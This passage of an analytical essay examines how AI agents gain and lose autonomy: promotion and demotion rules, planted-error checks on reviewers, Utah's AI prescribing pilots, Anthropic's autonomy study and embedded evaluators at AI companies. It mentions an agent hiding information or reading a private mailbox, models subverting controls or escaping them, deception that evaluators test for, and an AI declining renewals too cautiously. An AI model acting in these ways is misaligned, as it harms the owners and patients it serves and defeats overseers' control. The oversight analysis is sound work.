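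Three simulated experiments suggest that an agent can learn the best level of autonomy quickly. In the first, a robot repeated the same delivery across a campus, learning which crossings and doors it could manage. On the first trip, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By the 150th, after about 275 human responses in total, it did 87.5% of them alone and left the rest to a person. In the second, a robot made random deliveries. It needed about 450 trips and 375 responses, but it learned the best level for nearly the whole campus. In the third, a car learned to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It found the best level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 responses.

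Sixty responses may be enough to learn what a supervisor will accept, but they can't show that a manoeuvre is safe. Even after 60 passes without an accident, the car's accident rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three.

### What a careless supervisor teaches

Basich and colleagues describe a system that learns only from its supervisor's responses. They define competence for the robot and the supervisor together, and they note that the system is only as competent as the supervisor believes it to be. They worry about a supervisor who underrates a good robot and holds it back, but a supervisor who overlooks a bad robot's mistakes is more dangerous.

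Suppose the shop's agent gets 10% of supplier payments wrong and the owner overrides 13.6% of the wrong ones, the same catch rate as Anthropic's paid testers. The owner then overrides about one payment in 74. The agent correctly learns that the owner rarely objects, so supervision looks like a burden with little benefit. It asks to work alone, and the owner, who has missed most of its errors, agrees.

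This example meets the conditions of the proof because the owner is careless in a consistent way. More responses would only make the system more certain of the wrong conclusion. Designers could prevent this by building the true error rate and the £5,000 loss into the system's model of the task, but they would already need to know the error rate.

The system also stops learning at the highest level of autonomy, because a person who isn't involved gives no feedback. In the car experiment, the responses stopped once the car was doing everything alone. This is fine for a robot whose abilities stay fixed, as the proof in effect assumes. But when an office agent's supplier replaces the model every few months, the shop needs another way to detect that the agent has become worse.

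### A promotion rule for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule that fits office work better. The agent has a separate tier for each skill, so it could send refunds alone while still drafting payments. At first the agent only observes. It then writes drafts in a sandbox, and a person reviews all of them. Next it proposes real outputs, which a person approves before they take effect. At the top tier it works alone under monitoring.

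Moving from observing to the sandbox takes only a person's authorization. For each later step, the rule divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. If the clerk corrects 2 refunds in a window of 100, the rate is 2%. The agent moves up if it meets these conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
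2. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
3. If the organization has a validated way to score quality, a large enough share of the outputs reaches the required score.
4. A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

The agent can't increase its own autonomy. The system reduces the agent's autonomy on a skill, without a human decision, as soon as the skill's correction rate passes a set limit or the work looks too unfamiliar. To regain that autonomy, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, including a new authorization.

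The first condition has a strange effect on an agent that never needs correction. Its rate is zero in every window, and zero isn't lower than zero, so it never earns a promotion. Very good agents have nearly the same problem. The table shows how often an agent with a steady error rate would meet the condition, assuming windows of 100 refunds and a clerk who corrects every error:

| Agent's error rate | Chance of showing "improvement" at one check |
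|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 5% | 43% |

None of these agents is improving, so any that pass do so by chance. The worse agents pass more often because their observed rates vary more. The ceiling would usually stop the 5% agent, but nothing in the rule helps the flawless agent.

The condition makes more sense for an agent that learns from its corrections, as Weber and Taneja's does, because a falling rate suggests that the learning is working. But if an agent is already good enough, the shop doesn't need it to improve. Changing "lower" to "no higher" would let the flawless agent pass, but the steady 1% agent would still fail about a third of its checks by chance. A better rule would drop the comparison and require enough cases to bring the upper limit on the error rate below what the shop can accept.

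### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking the agent's work. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend periodic seeded checks, like adding wrong invoices to the clerk's payment queue. But their promotion formula doesn't use the results, so the shop would have to add its own condition.

Suppose the clerk corrects 1% of refunds but catches only 5 of 20 planted errors. If the agent's real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the clerk is catching a quarter of them, and the agent gets about 4% of refunds wrong. With only 20 planted errors, the clerk's true catch rate could be from 9% to 49%, which puts the agent's error rate between about 2% and 12%. The owner shouldn't promote the agent on this record.

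The shop could count a correction rate only if the clerk catches at least 18 of 20 planted errors. The agent's true error rate would then probably be at most one and a half times the recorded rate. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent really makes, because a clerk who spots a refund of £4,000 for a kettle may still miss one of £60 that should have been £40. The software also has to stop any planted refund that the clerk approves, and leave it out of the agent's record.

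Demotion also depends on the reviewer, and it becomes less reliable after a promotion because people check less. If the clerk now reviews one refund in ten, an agent that gets 4% wrong will have at most 0.4% of its refunds corrected. The shop therefore has to divide the corrections by the number of refunds the clerk reviewed, not the number the agent paid.

Nobody has yet shown that the Digital Apprentice rule promotes the right agents. Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested the quality of written answers and moved no agent up or down a tier, so it can't show how agents perform after a promotion. One model answered 40 to 60 prompts under each condition, and another scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether they gave a clear next step. Adding structured guidance based on a professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The score fell to 0.930 when the topics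 changed, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957.

### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah is trying out promotion in stages on real patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. An earlier pilot lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Both pilots reduce the physician's role in three stages:

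| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne treatments (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of 192 listed drugs | Topical treatments from preapproved options |

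If the physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 patients, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the AI's error rate at about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. Even 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction that a physician would have foreseen, the chance of seeing no such case would be 90% in the first 100 patients and 61% in the first 500.

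The first 100 cases also seem unlikely to be free of disagreements. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, so there could be up to about four disagreements in the first 100. With four, the upper limit on the disagreement rate would be about 9%. However, a disagreement may only mean that the physician prefers a different cream, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs. The narrow choice of treatments probably protects patients more than the evidence from the first 100 cases does.

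The renewal pilot is harder to justify. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the first stage covers little more than one patient per drug on average, and the drugs range from vitamin E to blood thinners. They are listed in nine classes, so an even spread would put about 28 patients in each. Even if no errors were found, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 10% for each class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. That would lower the limit to 1.2% per class, but the signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total.

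The agreement also doesn't set a score that the AI has to reach on any of its measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a physician. Progress through the stages therefore depends more on the number of patients than on the AI's performance. Under the agreement's terms, an AI that physicians disagreed with a third of the time could still move to the second stage after 250 patients, unless the state stepped in.

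The pilot has moved slowly and was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician raised the figure to 97%. Getting second opinions only on disagreements can only raise the figure, so for a balanced measure the company would also need second opinions on some of the renewals that the first physician approved.

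The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and found the rest too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more, which is reasonable, but the reviews so far would then be weaker evidence about the adjusted system. Those reviews also come from the company's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

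### How users widen autonomy without a rule

Most people who use agents have no stages to follow and simply allow more as they go along. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how this happens in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval, so that it never had to wait for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

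Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the work, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. By default, users then had to approve each action, so some may have just been changing a setting they had never wanted. Those who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

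Even if Anthropic is right, users may be widening autonomy because they feel comfortable, regardless of the agent's record. The study doesn't show whether users whose agents made fewer mistakes gave them more freedom.

Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers run on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. This low rate is less reassuring about whole jobs than about single actions, because a job can include many actions. If an agent looks up 124 records and then pays one supplier, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but that payment can still cost the shop £5,000.

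The study's boldest claim is that agents get less autonomy than they can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

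The METR estimate adds little. It measures capability at a 50% success rate, which is far too low for unsupervised work in most jobs. As Anthropic notes, it also measures how long a person would need rather than how long the agent runs. The longer turns fit the claim, but users may just have been bringing bigger jobs. The staff figures are the best evidence because autonomy and results improved together. However, the models were improving over the same months, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

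This evidence leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which are what would make more autonomy unsafe. The claim is probably true of software that people can easily test and restore, which is where most of the evidence comes from. It is unproven for payments and medicine, where Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly because the work is harder to check. An organization could test the claim by raising autonomy on a random half of its low-risk tasks, then having someone carefully review the results from both halves.

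Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on three of its plans on 14 August, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). In effect, this widened the agent's autonomy for all users on those plans at once, including those who had never tried it. Anthropic's evidence was about how well the automated reviewer works in general, so a user whose work is unusual or risky may have good reason to change the setting back.

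### What should trigger a demotion

The four approaches differ most in how an agent loses autonomy:

| | What widens autonomy | What withdraws it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence-aware system | Lower expected cost, with a person's permission for a new level | Refusals and overrides that make a lower level cheaper | Never |
| Digital Apprentice | A low and falling correction rate, with a person's authorization | A high correction rate or unfamiliar work, automatically | Never |
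| Utah renewals | The number of patients treated | The state or the company ends the pilot | After 12 months, with one possible extension |
| Claude Code users | The user's choice | The user's choice | Never |

Demotion should usually need less evidence than promotion because a mistaken demotion costs less. Requiring approval again for the shop agent's supplier payments costs £10 a month, for 20 checks at 50 pence each. Leaving an agent with a 1% error rate unchecked loses £1,000 a month on average. Even if the owner thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent has become that bad, demoting it is clearly worth £10 a month, provided whoever checks the payments catches a reasonable share of the errors.

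Refunds need a more patient rule. An agent with an acceptable 1% error rate will make at least one mistake in 40% of weeks, so demoting it after every mistake would keep it under almost constant supervision. The shop can instead count the errors in each 100 refunds that the clerk reviews:

| Errors that trigger demotion | Chance of demoting an agent that gets 1% wrong | Chance of demoting an agent that has slipped to 5% |
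|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% | 99% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 56% |

Three errors looks like a sensible trigger. It would wrongly demote a good agent about once in every 13 windows and catch most bad agents within one window.

The less the clerk reviews, the longer a window lasts. At 50 refunds a week, reviewing all of them fills a window in two weeks, but reviewing one in ten takes 20 weeks. In that time, an agent whose error rate had risen to 5% would get about 50 refunds wrong and cost the shop £2,000. This is a good reason to copy the middle stage of Utah's renewal pilot, in which the AI acts alone but a physician reviews every decision afterwards. Customers would get their refunds without waiting for the clerk, and the shop would find out just as quickly if the agent got worse. It could move to a small sample later, once it had other warning signs, such as customers'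 complaints.

Some events, such as a change of model, should trigger a demotion the first time they happen. If the agent hides something from the owner or goes looking in a private mailbox even once, the shop should demote it for both refunds and payments, although it promotes each skill separately. A refund mistake is weak evidence of how the agent handles payments, whereas dishonesty or disregard for limits could appear in any job.

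A rising correction rate doesn't always mean the agent has become worse. Weber and Taneja also consider whether the professional's own methods or the standard for judging the work has changed. If the owner shortens the returns period from 60 days to 30, the clerk will correct many refunds that would have been right a week earlier. The shop can demote the agent first and work out the cause afterwards, because the remedy here is to update the agent's instructions rather than watch it for months.

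The timing of a demotion also matters. In the car experiment, the car could wait for approval before it moved into the oncoming lane, but stopping there would have been dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore let it either drive under supervision or hand over to a person once it was in that lane. The shop should normally apply a demotion from the next refund, so that no refund is left half finished.

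Pausing an agent should be much easier than promoting it. In Utah's renewal pilot, any pharmacist or patient can send a single renewal to a physician, but only the state's AI office or the company can end the pilot, at any time and for any reason. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had learned about the pilot only once it was running and asked for an immediate suspension. According to Hooper Lundy, the state refused because the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" and licensed physicians were overseeing that stage. This answer was fair while a physician approved every renewal, but it would be weak in the later stages. The AI office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

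Changing the terms can also take more than one party's agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, requires all parties to sign any change to Nolla's safety plan. This prevents Nolla from loosening its safeguards unilaterally, but it also seems to prevent the state from tightening them unilaterally. An agreement could avoid this by requiring everyone's consent to loosen a limit but letting any one party tighten it.

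The shop could let any clerk pause the agent but let only the owner restart it. If a clerk pauses it for a bad reason, the shop loses a few hours of the agent's work. The agent can also give up autonomy on a single case by asking what to do. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether it asked at the right moments.

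An expiry date ends an agent's autonomy even if nobody notices a problem, unless the arrangement is renewed. Both Utah agreements last 12 months, and Doctronic has to request its one extension at least 30 days before the end. The shop could let its agent handle refunds alone for six months or until the model changes, whichever comes first. To renew the arrangement, the owner would need about 300 recently reviewed refunds and a recent test of the clerk with planted errors. If the owner is too busy to check this evidence, the agent goes back to asking for approval. This means a few weeks of unnecessary checks, but it stops the agent from working alone on the basis of an old record.

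## Who should certify competence

Each renewal needs a signature from someone who has looked at the evidence and will be accountable for the decision. In the shop, the owner signs, but the owner wants to save the clerk's time and knows little about the model inside the agent. The agent's developer knows the model well but earns more when shops use the agent more. An outsider might judge more fairly, but only with enough information from both the owner and the developer.

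### What a certifier needs

A certifier needs access to the whole agent, including its model, instructions, tools and logs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, miss too much. Some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally, and many depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the shop's case supports that conclusion, since no test of the model alone could show whether the £600 cap on refunds works.

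Access is of little use to a certifier who doesn't know the work. An expert on deceptive AI, for example, may not know that a supplier rarely changes banks twice in a month. The certifier should also be independent of anyone who profits from the approval, be able to withdraw it, and lose something if it turns out to be wrong.

| Candidate | Access | Knowledge of the work | Independence | Power to withdraw | Liability |
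|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full for the model, little for the shop | Knows the model better than the job | Low | Can withdraw the product | Often limited by contract |
| Deploying organization | Its own logs and records | High | Low, since it saves on checks | Full | Bears many of the losses |
| Individual user | Their own sessions | High for their own job | Low | Can change their own settings | Varies |
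| Outside evaluator | What the developer allows | Knows models better than jobs | Depends on ties and funding | Usually none | Mostly reputation |
| Insurer or private standards body | What the contract requires | Knows risks better than jobs | Mixed, since it earns fees or premiums | Can end cover or a certificate | An insurer pays claims |
| Professional body | Usually little | High | Its members may lose work to the agent | Mostly over its own members | Low |
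| State regulator | What the law lets it demand | Varies | High, apart from politics and lobbying | High | Mostly political |

No candidate certifier does well on all five conditions. How much each condition matters depends on who a mistake would hurt. If the agent pays a false invoice, the shop loses the £5,000, so the owner has good reason to judge the agent honestly and mainly lacks expertise. If the agent leaks the customer list, the customers suffer much of the harm while the shop keeps the savings. An independent certifier is therefore most valuable where a mistake would hurt people who had no part in the decision.

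### When Boeing certified its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, partly because they know the aircraft and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had originally limited MCAS to moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The transport department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. It is as if the shop had raised its agent's refund limit from £100 to over £400 and kept relying on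 the old approval.

The inquiries agreed that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, but they differed over delegation. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA was too little involved to assess MCAS independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, but it thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed engaged. Experts appointed by the transport secretary defended the delegation system as effective.

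A House committee was harsher in 2020, finding that Boeing had withheld crucial information, including that a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

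The FAA was independent of Boeing and could refuse approval, but it didn't know what it was approving, and the Boeing employees who had the access and knowledge to judge weren't independent. Congress still lets the FAA delegate certification to a manufacturer's employees, but it now requires the FAA to approve those employees and penalises managers who interfere with them. An AI developer that certifies its own agents would have the same conflict of interest, without a regulator to approve the staff who do the certifying.

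### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading AI companies have begun to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had started to get "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

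METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can hold back. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could disclose that this had happened, but readers still have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see, as readers of a company's accounts have to trust the auditor. Auditors, however, work under licences, strict rules on independence and the threat of lawsuits, and AI evaluators mostly don't.

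OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

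Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, can request redactions and forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. The publishing ban matters little to a shop, which can only use released models, but it keeps the public from seeing results about the internal use that Apollo considers most dangerous.

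Critics mainly complain that assessors have less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's chat system, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx also objected that assessors can talk freely only to pre-approved employees, who may not know what the assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but agrees that it falls short of the promise. Transluce also considers its own access well short of an employee's.

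An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The second objection is stronger, because METR could not resolve it by changing its staff or offices.

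Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI and so benefits when they trust AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

These evaluators' work helps assess whether a model hides what it is doing or pursues aims of its own, which a shop has almost no way to test. A public finding on this would be useful even with gaps in the evidence, though none of these evaluators certifies agents to issue refunds.

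### What an autonomy certificate would certify

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a more formal document, the autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company could issue it. The process would go like this:

1. The developer gives the certifier a working agent, deployed privately for testing.
2. The developer also submits an *autonomy case*, an argument with evidence that the agent stays at a given level or below. For level 4, this might include records of the agent asking before every payment.
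3. The certifier runs private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case claims.
4. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate for that combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings. If not, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

The certificate would accompany the agent's data so other developers and agents could read it. For instance, a supplier's invoicing agent could see that the shop's agent needs a person's approval to pay, and allow an extra day before sending a reminder. The developer would have to renew the certificate after any change, even moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

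Such a certificate would show that an agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy, not that it performs well at that level. An agent that asks before every payment but proposes the wrong amount 10% of the time could earn a level 4 certificate. A level 5 certificate would prove nothing, because no agent can exceed the top of the scale. Developers who wanted the most autonomy for their agents would therefore face the weakest requirement.

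The proposal calls for closer evaluation of how agents at levels 4 and 5 plan their work. Assisted evaluation, described in the same essay, measures the least help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, and it could supply the missing test. A useful certificate would state the agent's level, the error rate the certifier measured, the kind of task and the conditions.

### Certificates for particular jobs

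Medicine has had something like this since 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It was the first such program to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. The authorization covers adults with diabetes whose photographs are taken with a particular camera, and excludes patients with certain eye conditions and treatments.

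A clinic therefore knows that IDx-DR will miss about one case in eight, and which patients that figure applies to. But IDx-DR does one narrow job and takes no actions. An office agent has to handle whatever people write to it, and its supplier may replace its model before a comparable trial is finished.

The nearest equivalents for AI agents don't certify competence at a particular job. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance, publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1. Certification involves an outside audit of the developer's controls and technical tests for problems such as data leaks, harmful output and unsafe use of tools. This helps buyers but doesn't establish how often an agent pays the right refund. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, certifies how an organization manages AI rather than any particular agent. Utah's prescribing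 pilots authorize an AI for a particular job, but the agreement on prescription renewals sets no minimum score for the AI.

### Driverless permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars in stages. A company first gets a permit to test with a safety driver, then one to test without, then one to deploy its cars to the public. To charge passengers for rides, it needs separate permits from the state's utilities commission. The company must describe the conditions its cars can handle, certify that they can't drive themselves outside those conditions, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

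The permit can then set its own limits. In 2021 the DMV let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, deploy cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles an hour, in nothing worse than light rain or fog. In August 2023, Cruise got permission to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. A week later, after a collision with a fire engine, it agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

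On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators about the crash.

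Unlike an embedded evaluator, the state could take Cruise's cars off the road at once and without Cruise's consent. It let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension was a demotion rather than a ban. But much of the state's evidence came from Cruise, the same weakness the FAA had with Boeing. A regulator that relies on an applicant's evidence needs direct access to the raw data, such as the full video, and the power to penalize applicants for hiding it.

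### What the EU and Singapore ask

Few governments license AI agents this way. The EU's AI Act and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, divide duties between developers and deployers instead:

| | EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary |
| Developer | Manages risks, documents the system, makes logging and human oversight possible, tests accuracy | Builds in controls, tests the agent, agrees with others who is responsible for what |
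| Deployer | Follows the instructions, assigns trained people to oversee it, monitors it, keeps logs for at least six months | Picks suitable jobs, limits tools and data, sets points for human approval, widens use gradually |
| Who judges compliance | Usually the developer, with an outside body for some uses | The organization itself |

The EU's high-risk list is based on what a system is used for, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit applicants, rather than how much autonomy it has. An agent that issues refunds and pays suppliers would normally fall outside the list, even at level 5. If the shop repurposed the same agent to rank job applicants, the shop could take on the developer's duties as well as the deployer's. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like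 hiring.

Singapore's framework fits the shop better because it directly addresses what an agent can access, whether its actions are reversible and when a person should approve them. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much to oversee it well, but it is voluntary. Neither the framework nor the EU's rules give the shop an independent judgement that its agent is competent at refunds. The EU also relies on developers to assess most high-risk systems, which repeats part of the arrangement that failed at Boeing.

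### Who pays when the certificate is wrong

A certifier who is held responsible for mistakes has a reason to look for them. *Levels of Autonomy*, a separate paper on liability for AI agents, proposes using levels of autonomy to help decide who is responsible for harm. Its case study is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a company is responsible for how an authorized car drives itself, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the driving while the system is in control.

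The same idea could work for agents. If a developer sells an agent as fit to pay suppliers unsupervised in stated conditions, it could be liable for wrong payments made in those conditions. The shop would be liable if it used the agent elsewhere or ignored a warning. This would make developers more cautious about claiming level 5. But a developer might avoid liability by claiming only level 4 and leaving the shop with an approval step that catches few mistakes. The developer should therefore remain partly liable when it knows that approvers usually miss the type of error that occurred.

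When someone is liable for an agent's mistakes, the price of insuring against them can show how competent the insurer thinks the agent is. The shop makes 240 supplier payments a year. At a 1% error rate it would expect to lose £12,000, and at 0.01% only £120. An insurer that offered full cover for £200 would be betting its own money that the agent is very reliable, which is stronger evidence than a certificate from someone with nothing at stake. But insurers have short records, and new models keep making them out of date. Insurers may also exclude the worst losses, and they have no reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as an agent reading the owner's private mail.

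A developer remains responsible for the safety of its models even when another organization evaluates them. Anthropic accepts this responsibility for its own models in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This is the right default, since a small nonprofit could hardly pay for a disaster it failed to predict, and the threat of liability would drive most evaluators away. But it leaves evaluators with little to lose except their reputation, which makes their independence more important.

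### Whether the state should license evaluators

If developers can choose their evaluators, they can choose lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. The state could license evaluators, set standards for their expertise and independence, and withdraw licences.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, but not to hold a licence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Developers therefore couldn't pay for a particular result, but evaluators would know that a developer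 could hire someone else next time.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An agent that sent £5,000 to the wrong account in each of 100,000 shops would meet neither condition.

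Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wants. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised revisions after the backlash.

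Opponents of licensing object to its cost, the delay, the scarcity of expertise and the advantage it gives to established firms. Cost seems the weakest of these objections for the largest developers. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require them to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Three such assessments a year would occupy fewer than two people full-time, and even ten times as many people would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. The expense would be a much greater burden for a start-up with ten employees, which is a reason to exempt small developers unless their models are among the most capable.

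Delay is a better objection. If a developer replaces its model every three months but must wait for an eleven-week review before each release, customers will always be using an old model, even when the new one fixes a dangerous fault. Evaluators already inside the company can shorten the wait by starting during training, but they then depend more on the company's cooperation.

The hardest problem is finding evaluators who are both expert and independent. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked with those who build them, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude many of the best evaluators. Huo (2026) also reports doubts about the science of evaluation in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A licence that required today's tests could entrench methods that models can already recognise, along with the few organizations that know how to run them.

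A sensible compromise would be to license evaluators based on their independence and access rather than on any fixed set of tests. They would have to disclose their ties, publish their methods and report what a company refused to show them. A public body could assign them to developers and pay them from an industry levy, so that no developer could choose or dismiss its own evaluator. Requiring state approval before the release of every model is harder to justify, but it makes sense where a mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

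### One certificate for the model, another for the job

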